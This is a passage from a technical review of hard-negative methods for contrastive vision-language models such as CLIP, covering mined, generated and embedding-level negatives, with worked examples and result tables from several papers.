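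To see the problem in numbers, imagine a batch with two photographs taken a second apart on the same beach. Their captions are "Two dogs run along the beach" and "A pair of dogs running by the sea", and both are true of both photographs. For the first photograph, its own caption scores 0.30, the other true caption 0.29, a genuine hard negative ("Two dogs sleep on the beach") 0.28, and 98 unrelated captions 0.10. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax shares are:

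| Loss | Own caption | Other true caption | Genuine hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| DiHT weights, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Ordinary loss, other true caption removed | 88% | – | 12% |

The ordinary loss pushes the other true caption away almost three times as hard as the genuine negative, the caption about sleeping dogs. Reweighting by similarity strengthens both pushes, but most of the increase falls on the true caption. VSE++ would not push the sleeping-dogs caption away at all.

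Training also pulls the second photograph's caption toward that photograph and pushes it away from the first. Because the two photographs have almost the same embedding, the pull and push nearly cancel. Training can then lower the loss only by separating the photographs using differences such as framing or compression artifacts. If this happens often, the encoder could become more sensitive to details that a robust model should ignore.

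### Filters and relabelling

The simplest safeguard is to cap similarity. *InterBERT* (2020), which introduced an early vision-language model, compared captions by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. It discarded every caption that scored 0.5 or more against the original and took the 30 most similar of the rest. Only 20% of the negatives in training came from this list, and the others were random. This kind of cap removes near-copies but would keep the second beach caption, which describes the same scene in mostly different words.

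Another option is to use a trained model to identify which mismatches are real. MAFA detects false negatives with a fixed pretrained model, BLIP-129M, so its success depends on how well that model handles the new data. *FALCON* (2025) introduced a method that adapts to the data during training. It beat MAFA by 2.4% on average in one controlled comparison and by 11.9% on DataComp, a web dataset quite unlike BLIP-129M's training data. *FALCON* reported these figures for its own method. They also compare two ways of handling false negatives, so they don't show how much either improves on ignoring them.

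Some methods relabel likely false negatives as positives instead of dropping them. *FFF* (2024) finds them by comparing images with images, captions with captions, and images with captions. Similar captions alone turned out to be poor evidence of a match, so pairs found that way must also pass an image-to-caption check. The method uses a yes-or-no loss like SigLIP's, which allows an image to have several correct captions.

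Chest X-rays are an extreme case because radiologists write the same sentence about many patients. *SentZero* (2026) flags a pair as a false negative if a sentence from one patient's report also appears in the text for another. It leaves the pair in the contrastive loss but adds a second term that pulls the sentence towards the parts of the image that fit it best.

Filtering can also remove too much, because a detector based on similarity will discard genuine hard negatives along with false negatives. In a 2023 experiment with the vision-language model ALBEF, researchers removed different proportions of the suspected false negatives during pretraining. Removing some improved zero-shot retrieval, but removing too many made it worse.

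### Searching for whole pairs

Wang and colleagues' own method, HELIP, looks for image-text pairs in which both halves are close to the target. One pretrained encoder compares the images and another compares the captions. HELIP sets any similarity below 0.5 to zero and multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\tilde{s}^{\,\text{image}}_{ij}\times\tilde{s}^{\,\text{text}}_{ij}$$

A pair whose caption is almost identical to the target's (similarity 0.95) but whose photograph is very different (0.3) scores zero, while a pair with a similarity of 0.7 for both scores 0.49. HELIP keeps the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each target and draws from them to fill out the training batches.

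This rule excludes repeated captions on unrelated pictures, but it doesn't exclude the two beach photographs, which would score near the top. In one published example, the target caption is "people tour and enjoy the public park during summer", and HELIP selected a pair captioned "people enjoying a sunny day at the public park", which may well describe the target photograph too.

An added loss term probably limits the damage by penalizing any ordinary caption that scores higher than a selected hard one. This should place the hard captions between the true caption and the rest, instead of pushing them as far away as possible. Wang and colleagues tested the selected pairs and the loss term on SLIP, a variant of CLIP with extra image-only training. The selected pairs raised average accuracy over six classification datasets from 37.1% to 40.4%, and adding the loss term raised it to 41.6%.

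HELIP continues the training of an existing model on its original data. The zero-shot results on ImageNet include:

| Starting model | Pairs in training data | Before | After HELIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3 million | 19.04% | 19.86% |
| SLIP | 3 million | 23.00% | 26.05% |
| CLIP | 12 million | 30.27% | 32.05% |
| SLIP | 12 million | 41.17% | 45.64% |
| SLIP | 15 million | 25.29% | 35.43% |
| CLIP | 29 million | 42.32% | 46.33% |

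The last row is the most convincing because it has a control. Continuing to train that model with the ordinary loss left it at 42.25%, so extra training doesn't explain the four-point gain. The ten-point gain in the row above deserves more caution because that SLIP model scored 34.30% when its developers tested it with a different evaluation set-up, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the phrasing of the class names in the test. Wang and colleagues also used ImageNet accuracy to decide when to stop training, which slightly inflates the ImageNet results.

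The search takes a manageable amount of compute. For 12 million pairs, it took 9 hours and 11 minutes on eight V100 GPUs. Searching only a random three million candidates cut this to 2 hours and 18 minutes, and SLIP's accuracy was 45.07%, nearly as high as after the full search.

The tests covered classification and retrieval on clean images, but not corrupted images or the standard shifted versions of ImageNet. HELIP also helped models trained on noisy web data, but noise in the training captions is a different problem from noise in the test images. It is still unknown whether better-chosen pairs help with blur.

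### Starting from the model's own mistakes

HELIP picks its pairs with separate encoders, so they are not necessarily pairs that the model being trained gets wrong. *RePair*, from August 2026, starts from the errors themselves. For example, a search for someone playing chess alone returns a picture of several people around a chessboard. Most of the picture fits, and one detail is wrong. The pipeline turns errors like this into training pairs in four steps:

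1. **Search.** CLIP ViT-B/32 searches the training set in both directions. After excluding the annotated matches, RePair keeps the five highest-ranked wrong captions for each image and the single highest-ranked wrong image for each caption.
2. **Check.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, confirms that the annotated match is correct and that the supposedly wrong result is not also a good answer.
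3. **Edit.** Gemini writes an instruction for the smallest change that would make the result right, such as removing the other chess players. It edits captions itself, and the image generator Flux2-9B edits pictures. Of three attempts, RePair keeps the one closest to the original error.
4. **Train.** The edited version serves as a hard positive and the unedited one as a hard negative. They meet in a small grid of three images and three captions, with three matching pairs and six mismatches. The ordinary contrastive loss runs alongside on the original pairs only.

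The researchers fine-tuned the model on 29,000 COCO images and averaged the results over three random seeds. The controls are unusually informative:

| Training on COCO | Recall@1, captions | Recall@1, images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.54% | 44.15% |
| Unedited errors as negatives | 60.83% | 44.20% |
| Edited pairs not based on the model's errors | 60.54% | 43.69% |
| Full grid without hard positives | 61.64% | 44.92% |
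| No check in step 2 | 61.98% | 44.87% |
| Complete method | 62.64% | 46.11% |

Using the mined errors as plain negatives added only 0.29 points for caption retrieval, or about 15 of the 5,000 test images. Editing examples the model had not got wrong was no better than plain fine-tuning. The gain depended on both the real errors and the edits, and roughly half of it disappeared without the hard positives, so hard negatives don't explain the whole improvement.

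The fifth row shows that checking for false negatives adds 0.66 points for captions and 1.24 for images in this pipeline. The check also removes bad annotations, so not all of this gain comes from removing false negatives. On COCO, 72% to 74% of the rejected candidates failed because the "wrong" result was a good match. In a sample of 400 decisions, people agreed with about 90% of the check's acceptances.

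RePair used 107,000 synthetic examples, fewer than any rival method in the comparison. The rival that did best on caption retrieval used a language model to write false captions and reached 61.92% with 145,000 examples. RePair's language-model calls cost about $80 for COCO, on top of the computing needed to generate 180,000 images. Its results depend a good deal on the quality of the image editor. With InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, image retrieval fell to 43.86%, below plain fine-tuning. On a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the gains shrank to 1.5 points for caption retrieval and 0.75 for image retrieval.

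All of these tests used undamaged images and captions, as did the search in step 1. RePair therefore corrects the mistakes a model makes on undamaged data, which may differ from the ones it makes on blurred images.

### Similar in meaning or similar in appearance

Which examples count as close depends on what the search compares. In German Sign Language, for example, the signs for "Europe" and "October" look alike, while the sign for "Scandinavia" looks quite different from both. A search by meaning would pair "Europe" with "Scandinavia", which a model can easily tell apart on video.

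Lee, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Hardness Is Not Visual Hardness*, compared the two kinds of search on captioned weather forecasts in sign language. Their method finds words whose signs have similar video embeddings and substitutes them into the captions. The alternatives chose substitutes using word vectors (FastText) or language models (RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini). In the fine-grained test, a model had to pick the true caption for a video from among 40 false ones, each with one word changed. These are the Recall@1 scores for one of their two models:

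| Source of the negatives | Fine-grained test | Ordinary caption retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.8% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 29.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.7% | 66.6% |
| FastText | 43.8% | 64.3% |
| Similar-looking signs | 49.1% | 67.4% |

Negatives chosen by appearance did best on the fine-grained test and reduced ordinary caption retrieval performance the least. The other model showed the same pattern. But the test favours these negatives somewhat, because Lee and colleagues selected the words to change by the same visual-similarity rule that they used in training, and ten of the 40 false captions came from their own method. Negatives based on meaning also helped a lot, so the two kinds of similarity evidently overlap. The visual search found "cold" for "winter", for example, which is also close in meaning, and swapping one for the other could easily leave a weather caption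 true.

The same choice between visual similarity and word similarity comes up with ordinary photographs. A wolf and a husky look more alike than a cat and a dog do, although "cat" and "dog" are closer as everyday words. Image damage complicates the choice further. Blur, for example, can make two things look alike that are easy to distinguish in a sharp picture, and a search over clean images would be unlikely to pair them.

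## Writing negative captions and generating negative images

Searching a dataset can only find negatives it already contains, and few datasets contain both a brown dog with a white frisbee and a white dog with a brown one. Other methods create the missing example. Most of them start by editing the caption because this takes little effort. Some then generate an image to match the new caption or alter the embedding of the real image.

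*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the first section's point about word order. It proves, under idealized assumptions about how captions arise, that two text encoders can both reach the lowest possible loss even though only one of them separates a caption from versions with swapped, replaced or added words.

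### Swapping and replacing words

NegCLIP, the model from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses the simplest edit. A parser labels each word's part of speech, and a program swaps two words or phrases of the same kind. For the caption "a brown dog holding a white frisbee", swapping the adjectives gives "a white dog holding a brown frisbee", and swapping the nouns gives "a brown frisbee holding a white dog".

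The false captions enter the image-to-text half of the loss as extra wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(s'_{im}/\tau)}$$

Here $s'_{im}$ is the similarity between image *i* and the false caption made from caption *m*. For each image, the model now has to pick the correct caption out of 2*N* instead of *N*. Usually, the only hard negative among the *N* added captions is the one edited from the image's own caption. The text-to-image half of the loss stays the same. NegCLIP also adds similar photographs from the dataset to each batch, so its results reflect both generated negatives and ones already in the dataset.

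*TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues) compares several fine-tuned models on SugarCrepe. CLIP scored 73.1% before fine-tuning and 74.7% after plain fine-tuning, while NegCLIP scored 80.6%, so little of NegCLIP's gain comes from fine-tuning alone.

A replacement needs only one suitable word in the caption, while a swap needs two of the same kind. SVLC, a 2023 method from Doveh and colleagues, either takes the new word from a fixed list, such as a list of colours, or hides a word and has a language model fill the gap. The list could give "a brown dog holding a red frisbee". The language model could produce "a white ball", but it could also produce "a white disc", which would leave the caption true. In the comparison by Patel and colleagues, SVLC scored 77.8% with the lists alone and 73.6% with both methods.

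DAC, from the same group, scored 86.4%, the highest in that comparison. It also improves the true captions by adding descriptions of details, which come from a language model or from segments of the image. Because of this, and because the published models differ in their training data, DAC's lead doesn't show how much the false captions contributed.

### Editing a list of what is in the picture

A program given only the caption has no information about what else is in the photograph. A scene graph can supply this information by listing the objects in a picture, with their attributes and relations. For the frisbee photograph, it would contain a brown dog, a white frisbee and the relation "dog, holding, frisbee".

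Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2026), in *HNC*, a paper first published in 2023, use scene graphs to produce a dataset called Hard Negative Captions. A program fills in one of 12 templates to make a true caption, then changes one piece of it. From the frisbee photograph it could make:

- **Attribute:** "The dog is white."
- **Relation:** "The dog is to the left of the tree", when the dog is to its right.
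- **Count:** "There are two dogs."
- **Existence:** "There is no dog that is holding the frisbee."

Where possible, the program takes the wrong value from elsewhere in the same scene, so that a model can't reject the caption just because it mentions something that isn't in the image. It also excludes implausible values, such as a table as something a person eats, and tries to keep word combinations about as common in the false captions as in the true ones. It produces 16.4 million training captions for about 75,000 images.

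Dönmez and colleagues trained older models, such as ViLBERT and VisualBERT, which process an image and a caption together and output a probability *p* that they match. They used a yes-or-no loss like SigLIP's, with $-\log p$ for a true caption and $-\log(1-p)$ for a false one.

Training on Hard Negative Captions raised accuracy from 48.3% to 66.4% for ViLBERT and from 48.3% to 67.9% for VisualBERT on a test of 3,201 human-written captions for 100 images, where guessing gives 50%. Training on FOIL, an older and much smaller set of false captions, raised accuracy to only 51.6% and 50.5%. A random subset of Hard Negative Captions the same size as FOIL still did better, with 54.1% and 58.6%, so both the quality and the quantity of the captions seem to matter.

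The gains were smaller on VALSE, a test with different kinds of caption that covers counting, plurals and other features of language. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 53.0% for ViLBERT and from 48.4% to 54.4% for VisualBERT. Accuracy on plurals, which have no template in the training data, improved by only one to three points. The method needs little computation, but it depends on images that already have detailed annotations.

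### Adding "no" and "not"

Negation is another way to make a caption false, as in "a brown dog not holding a white frisbee". But a negated caption can also be true, as in "a brown dog holding a white frisbee, but no cat around". Training needs both true and false negated captions, for the same reason it needs hard positives.

Training on captions with swapped words, as NegCLIP does, doesn't seem to teach a model about negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues added phrases about absent objects to search queries. On generated image pairs that differ by one object, NegCLIP's share of queries with the right image in the top five then fell by 23.0 percentage points, the largest drop among the five CLIP models compared. In a separate multiple-choice test, CLIP without fine-tuning chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer described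 what was present, and 3% when it described what was absent.

Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation, which raised recall on negated queries by 10%. *TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) builds such captions during training, without using a language model to write each one. For each image, it finds the most similar image in the batch and picks a noun that appears in that image's caption but not in the original image's caption. A template then produces a caption such as "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around". Each image also gets the negation of an unrelated caption. Both new captions should be true of the image, so they serve as extra matches and not as hard negatives. The method adds 2.5% to the training time.

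TNG-CLIP trains only the text encoder and keeps the image encoder fixed. On the multiple-choice test with COCO images, Cai and colleagues report that it averages 52.5%, against 46.9% for CLIP fine-tuned on the larger synthetic dataset, 16.3% for the original CLIP and 10.2% for NegCLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues measured 39% for the original CLIP on COCO, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

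### Choosing which word to change

A language model asked to write a false caption could change almost any word in the original. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, April 2026) argues that it should change a concrete one. Psychologists have collected concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words, which measure how directly people can perceive what a word refers to. "Dog" and "frisbee" are more concrete than a word for a style or mood.

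Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A parser finds the content words in the longest caption of a COCO image, and a program looks up their ratings.
2. The program samples one of the highest-rated words. It also balances objects and attributes, and gives priority to relations because they are rare.
3. The language model Qwen3-32B replaces only that word, with instructions to create a clear visual conflict. The frisbee caption might become "a brown cat holding a white frisbee".
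4. The image generator SDXL-Turbo redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.

Concrete words are better to replace because the change should be visible in the redrawn image. Replacing "dog" with "cat", for example, should give the model a clear difference to learn from. Replacing an abstract word may leave the image looking almost the same, and the loss then pushes apart an image and a caption that still match.

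Measurements on the generated data support this. The average similarity between the original and redrawn images, measured with the image model DINOv2, was 0.67 for words with low concreteness and 0.62 for words with high concreteness. A strong separate model also matched images to the right captions more often in the high-concreteness data, 92% of the time against 84%. The low-concreteness negatives are harder by this second measure, probably partly because some of their images don't show the edit. That would explain why the high-concreteness negatives are more useful even though they are easier.

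Im and colleagues also changed the loss. In the first section's example, the hard negative received nearly all of the push. In a real batch of 1,024 COCO pairs and their made partners, it received less than 20%, and the many easier captions together received the rest. Smaller batches raised its share but lowered the test scores. So they kept the batch size and added a margin $m_i$ to the scaled similarity of the hard negative, $s_{ii'}$, in the denominator:

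$$\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)+\exp(s_{ii'}/\tau+m_i)+\sum_{j\neq i,i'}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau),\qquad m_i=-2+\frac{4}{1+\exp\big((4-c_i)/0.15\big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the concreteness rating of the changed word. A rating of 4 gives a margin of zero, 4.3 gives about 1.5 and 3.7 gives about −1.5. In the first section's example, a margin of 2 would raise the hard negative's share from 12% to 50%, and a margin of −2 would cut it to 2%.

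The table gives average scores over three compositional benchmarks.

| Concreteness of the changed words | Ordinary loss | Loss with adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Random | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| High | 53.9 | 54.2 |

Unmodified CLIP averaged 47.9, NegCLIP 53.2 and DeGLA, the strongest competing method, 54.0. Choosing concrete words added 1.6 points with the ordinary loss but only 0.4 with the margin. A fixed margin of 1 reached 54.1, so adapting the margin to each word added almost nothing. On SugarCrepe alone, DeGLA was well ahead, with 89.2% against 83.0%.

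The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on COCO without negatives. The idea about concrete words has reasonable support, but the lead over earlier methods is too small to mean much.

### Drawing the false caption

TripletCLIP pairs every false caption with a generated image. The language model Mistral-7B rewrites each original caption so that it can't describe the same picture. For the frisbee photograph, it might write "a black dog carrying a red ball". This is a looser edit than swapping two words, because the model can change several things at once. SDXL-Turbo then generates an image from the new caption alone.

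Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(I,T;T')$ for NegCLIP's full loss, where *I* stands for the images, *T* for their captions and *T′* for the false captions. TripletCLIP uses this loss twice, with the drawn images *I′* in the second term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(I,T;T')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(I',T';T)$$

In the first term, the photograph must match "a brown dog holding a white frisbee" and not the rewritten caption. In the second, the drawing must match the rewritten caption and not the original. Neither term compares the drawing with the photograph as a match for the original caption. Although the drawing is called a negative image, it is used as the correct match for the rewritten caption.

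Patel and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch on 2.6 million image-caption pairs and tested each part of their method separately. The baseline, LaCLIP, uses web captions that a language model has cleaned up.

| Added to the baseline | SugarCrepe | Retrieval (Recall@5) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Drawn images as wrong answers | 56.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
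| Rewritten captions as wrong answers | 61.7% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Both, with the TripletCLIP loss | 63.5% | 16.4% | 7.3% |

The negative captions account for most of the compositional gain. Adding the generated images raises the compositional score by less than two points but nearly doubles the retrieval and ImageNet scores. These models are very weak because they were trained on so little data, and the images supply 2.6 million new matching image-caption pairs, so the extra variety could explain much of the improvement. Patel and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing half of the real pairs with generated ones. TripletCLIP still beat the baseline on SugarCrepe and retrieval, and roughly matched it on ImageNet.

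With 8.6 million pairs, SugarCrepe scores were 63.5% for the baseline, 68.0% for NegCLIP, 72.9% for rewritten captions alone and 74.5% for TripletCLIP. On Winoground, a small test with two photographs and two captions that share the same words, TripletCLIP did slightly worse than the baseline. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP with the method gave 82.5% on SugarCrepe, two points above NegCLIP, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.3% to 45.9%. (Plain fine-tuning had already lowered it to 50.0%.)

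Another experiment tested which encoder benefits. With a fixed, pretrained image encoder and a new text encoder, TripletCLIP scored 62.3% on SugarCrepe and the baseline 63.7%. With a fixed text encoder and a new image encoder, TripletCLIP scored 69.2% and the baseline 58.9%. So the method changes how the image encoder represents pictures, which it would have to do to have any effect on blurred ones.

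Generating the data took longer than training on it. Writing 13 million captions took three days on eight A6000 GPUs, and generating the images took two days on 30 V100s. That comes to about 2,000 GPU-hours, while one training run on the larger dataset took up to 56 hours on a single A100.

Chen and colleagues edited the captions twice to make them harder. They report that this raised TripletCLIP's SugarCrepe average by 1.3 points on the smaller dataset and 2.1 on the larger, but averaging the seven category scores they list gives gains of only 0.4 and 0.7.

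### Changing the image features instead

AHNPL avoids drawing anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning*, first make false captions by swapping nouns or by having a language model fill in hidden words. They then subtract the embedding of the true caption from that of the false one, and add the difference to the embedding of the image:

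$$e_{I'}=e_I+(e_{T'}-e_T)$$

Suppose the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "a brown dog holding a white frisbee" and 0.28 with the same caption changed to "white dog", and the two captions have a similarity of 0.90 with each other. The new embedding then has a similarity of 0.19 with the true caption and 0.35 with the false one, so it behaves like the embedding of an image of a white dog, although no such image exists.

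An added loss term lowers the similarity between the real image and this altered version, and a matching term does the same for the two captions. The image term is meant to give the image encoder more training, but the shift comes entirely from the captions, so it contains no new information about what a white dog looks like. If the gradient also reaches the text encoder, the model could lower the image term just by moving the two captions further apart. The ablation tests the image and caption terms together, so it doesn't show whether the image term helps.

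The other new component is a margin that adapts during training. For an image *I*, its caption *T* and a false caption *T′*, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; S(I,T')-S(I,T)+M\big)$$

where *S* is the similarity and *M* is the average gap between true and false captions at the previous training step. If that average was 0.04, a pair with a gap of 0.05 adds nothing, and a pair with a gap of 0.01 adds 0.03. As the model improves, *M* rises, so training keeps concentrating on the pairs that lag behind.

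On ARO, the compositional test released with NegCLIP, CLIP averaged 61.1% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with hard negatives in the ordinary contrastive loss raised this to 76.8%, and the complete method raised it to 80.4%. CE-CLIP, the best earlier competing method, scored 79.7%. On VALSE, Huang and colleagues report 75.9% against 72.5% for CE-CLIP, but the two averages appear to weight the categories differently. A simple average of the nine listed scores gives 75.9% and 74.2%, half the reported lead.

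NAS changes the image at a finer level. Wang, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Grained Vision-Language Pretraining with Negative Augmented Samples*, start from ALBEF, whose image encoder divides a picture into patches and gives each patch an embedding. NAS adds a visual dictionary, a learned set of 2,048 typical patch embeddings, and replaces each patch with its nearest entry. To make a negative, it takes three more steps:

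1. It compares every patch with the embeddings of the whole caption and the whole image, and takes the 30% of patches with the highest average similarity as the main subject. In the frisbee photograph, these should mostly show the dog and the frisbee.
2. It replaces patches in this group with one of their three closest neighbours in the dictionary.
3. It trains the model to classify the altered image and the original caption as a mismatch.

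The group tested false captions and altered images separately and together. Winoground scores below are averages of its three measures.

| Model | ARO | Winoground | VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 74.5% | 18.1% | 71.5% |
| Dictionary, no added negatives | 76.7% | 21.3% | 72.2% |
| Dictionary and altered images | 78.8% | 22.5% | 73.9% |
| Dictionary and false captions | 92.4% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
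| Dictionary and both | 93.3% | 25.3% | 74.4% |

Training on false captions greatly improves ARO scores, largely because those captions contain the same kinds of edit as the test. On Winoground and VALSE, altered images help about as much as false captions, and using both works best. These gains are modest, though, and the final scores are probably a little inflated because the group compared dictionary sizes and replacement rates on the same two tests.

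### None of these tests used damaged inputs

The main methods differ in almost every part of their set-up, so their scores don't form a ranking.

| Method | Starting model | Training data | GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | COCO | Not compared here |
| Hard Negative Captions | ViLBERT, VisualBERT and three others | 16.4 million captions, 75,000 images | Not stated |
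| Concrete Jungle | CLIP ViT-B/32 | COCO and generated pairs | One H200 |
| TripletCLIP | ViT-B/32 from scratch | 2.6 or 8.6 million pairs, and as many generated ones | One A100 |
| AHNPL | CLIP, 151 million parameters | COCO | One A40 |
| NAS | ALBEF design | 2.9 million images, 4 million captions | Eight A800s |

These papers all measured robustness as the ability to tell similar captions or images apart, and some also measured ordinary classification and retrieval. None of the results above comes from blurred, noisy or compressed photographs, or from captions with typing errors.

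The abstract of *HNC* mentions robustness "under noisy visual input scenarios", meaning that some pictures had little to do with the accompanying question, not that they were damaged. An image search had automatically picked the pictures to go with common-sense questions. On this test, the model UNITER improved from 58.5% to 62.3%, while LXMERT stayed at about 55%.

### Faults in the generated pairs

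A generated negative is useful only if the caption sounds normal, the edit makes it false for the original image, and any new image shows the edit. Each of these conditions fails fairly often.

Word swaps frequently produce nonsense. Patel and colleagues list NegCLIP-style captions such as "A window looking through the dog at his owner" and "Two blue salmon are eating whales", which a model can reject without an image. Training a language model to tell true captions from false ones using the text alone can detect this problem. If the false captions read naturally, the model should do no better than 50%. Dönmez and colleagues ran this test repeatedly while developing their rules. The loose rules gave 66% and the strict ones about 58%, so some clues remained. An unusual number of objects, such as sofas, can also make a caption suspicious without the image. When they blanked out the image features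 of their trained models, the models still had an edge of about three points on object counts.

Having a language model write the negative captions helps with grammar, but the model has to be a good one. In the small-scale TripletCLIP experiments, captions from Gemma-2b gave a SugarCrepe score of 56.0%, below the 57.2% from captions made with NegCLIP's rules, while captions from Mistral-7B gave 61.7%.

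Other edits leave the caption true, which creates a false negative. One NegCLIP-style edit changes whales on a beach "surrounded by seaweed" to a beach "covered by seaweed". Another changes locomotives that "sit on the tracks" to locomotives "mounted on the tracks". A text-only test can't catch these edits because the new captions read well, so the captions have to be compared with the image. Dönmez and colleagues use the positions of the annotated objects to check whether a supposedly false relation, such as "to the left of", holds. RePair, from the previous section, makes this comparison with a language model that takes the image as input.

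Negation has the opposite problem, since a caption meant to be true may be false. A photograph may contain a boy even if its caption doesn't mention one. TNG-CLIP chooses absent objects from captions alone, so it will sometimes treat a present object as absent. For their test, Alhamoud and colleagues use object annotations where they exist and an object detector where they don't.

Image generators also fail to follow parts of their instructions. Patel and colleagues measured this by having a language model write five yes-or-no questions about each false caption, such as "Is the sea calm?", and having a second model, ViLT, answer them from the generated image. On average, 76% of the answers matched the caption, but this is a rough estimate because ViLT also makes mistakes. If an image doesn't include the edit and still shows a brown dog, TripletCLIP's loss pulls it towards the wrong caption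 and away from the right one.

A pretrained CLIP can filter out some of the bad drawings by scoring how well each one fits its caption. Patel and colleagues used it to select the best 1.4 million pairs and their negatives from the larger dataset. A model trained on these scored 66.1% on SugarCrepe, compared with 63.5% for the model trained on all of the smaller dataset. Im and colleagues used DINOv2 to check edited photographs. If the two images have almost the same embedding, the edit probably failed. AHNPL and NAS produce no picture that a person could look at. In NAS, a replacement patch might represent the same thing as the original, so the altered image would still match the caption.

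The last fault, and the hardest to remove, is that generated images and captions have a recognizable style, which a model can learn instead of the content. With TripletCLIP, a model can get every generated negative right just by matching photographs with original captions and generated images with rewritten ones.

Patel and colleagues tested their models on 50,000 new examples from the same generators, each with a photograph, a drawing and their two captions. TripletCLIP chose the right caption for both images 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the baseline. They attribute part of this gain to spurious correlations in the data, which could also explain the lack of any gain on Winoground, which people wrote by hand. The model trained with only rewritten captions as wrong answers scored 37%, probably because it had learned to give rewritten captions low scores even when they described the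 drawing correctly.

Testing on pairs made by people or by a different generator can expose this shortcut. Generating new images for some of the *true* captions with the same generator would control for it more directly during training, because an image's style would no longer indicate which caption belongs to it.

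## Making hard negatives from embeddings

Generating the captions and images for TripletCLIP took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and many of the images didn't match their captions. Building negatives directly as embeddings takes less compute. The contrastive loss only compares vectors, and the encoders already compute thousands of them at every training step, so each new negative takes only a few more additions and multiplications. These negatives have no grammatical errors or drawing style that could reveal them as generated, but people can't inspect an embedding to check that it is really a mismatch.

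Huang and colleagues' arithmetic in AHNPL still needs an edited caption, but the methods below need only the embeddings of the real images and captions in the batch.

### Origins in image-only training

The idea comes from networks that learn from photographs alone, by matching two altered copies of the same photograph and distinguishing them from a stored queue of other photographs. In *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020) found that fewer of the stored negatives had noticeable softmax weight as training went on. Their method, MoCHi, creates new hard negatives by mixing the embeddings of pairs of the hardest existing ones. It also mixes hard negatives with the embedding of the photograph itself, keeping the photograph's share below half.

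*SynCo* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) extended this to six constructions. After 200 passes over ImageNet, a simple classifier trained on the network's features reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.5% without synthetic negatives and 66.9% for MoCHi. Over 800 passes, using synthetic negatives throughout lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 70.7%, while switching them off halfway raised it to 71.6%. The gains were therefore small even in the setting the method was designed for, and too many hard negatives reduced accuracy.

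### The six constructions

In October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the same six constructions in CLIP-type training. Write $v$ for the embedding of an image, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for two wrong captions drawn at random from the 256 in the batch that are most similar to it. Each construction makes a synthetic caption, which is then rescaled to length 1:

| Construction | Formula before rescaling | Setting |
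|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | $\alpha v+(1-\alpha)n_1$ | α between 0 and 0.5 |
| Extrapolation | $n_1+\beta(n_1-v)$ | β between 1 and 1.5 |
| Mixing | $\gamma n_1+(1-\gamma)n_2$ | γ between 0 and 1 |
| Noise | $n_1+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$ | σ = 0.01 |
| Gradient step | $n_1+\delta\,\nabla_{n_1}(v^\top n_1)$ | δ = 0.01 |
| Sign step | $n_1+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{n_1}(v^\top n_1)\big)$ | η = 0.01 |

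The image-to-text loss includes the synthetic captions in its denominator as extra negatives. The text-to-image loss does the same with synthetic images, which are made by the same formulas with the roles of image and caption swapped.

The gradient of $v^\top n_1$ with respect to $n_1$ is $v$, so the gradient step adds 1% of the image embedding $v$ to the caption embedding. The sign step moves each of the caption embedding's 512 entries up or down by 0.01, matching the sign of the corresponding entry of $v$. Only mixing and noise don't use the image.

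Two-dimensional vectors show how differently these behave. Let the image be $v=(1,0)$, its true caption $(0.8,0.6)$, and the two wrong captions $n_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $n_2=(0.28,0.96)$. Their similarities to the image are the first entries: 0.8, 0.6 and 0.28. Interpolation with α = 0.4 gives

$$0.4\,(1,0)+0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.76,0.48),$$

which has length 0.90. Dividing by the length gives $(0.85,0.53)$, so this "wrong" caption has a similarity of 0.85 to the image and beats the true one. Extrapolation with β = 1.2 gives $(0.12,1.76)$, or $(0.07,1.00)$ after rescaling, and the similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.07. Mixing the two wrong captions equally gives $(0.45,0.89)$, with a similarity of 0.45.

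In this example, the mixture is easier than the harder of its two parents. With hundreds of dimensions, it can be harder than both, because averaging cancels part of what the two captions don't share and rescaling magnifies the rest. If two captions each have a similarity of 0.28 to an image and 0.51 to each other, their mixture has a similarity of 0.32 to the image. That would be higher than the true caption's 0.30 in the first section's example.

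### The gap between image and caption embeddings

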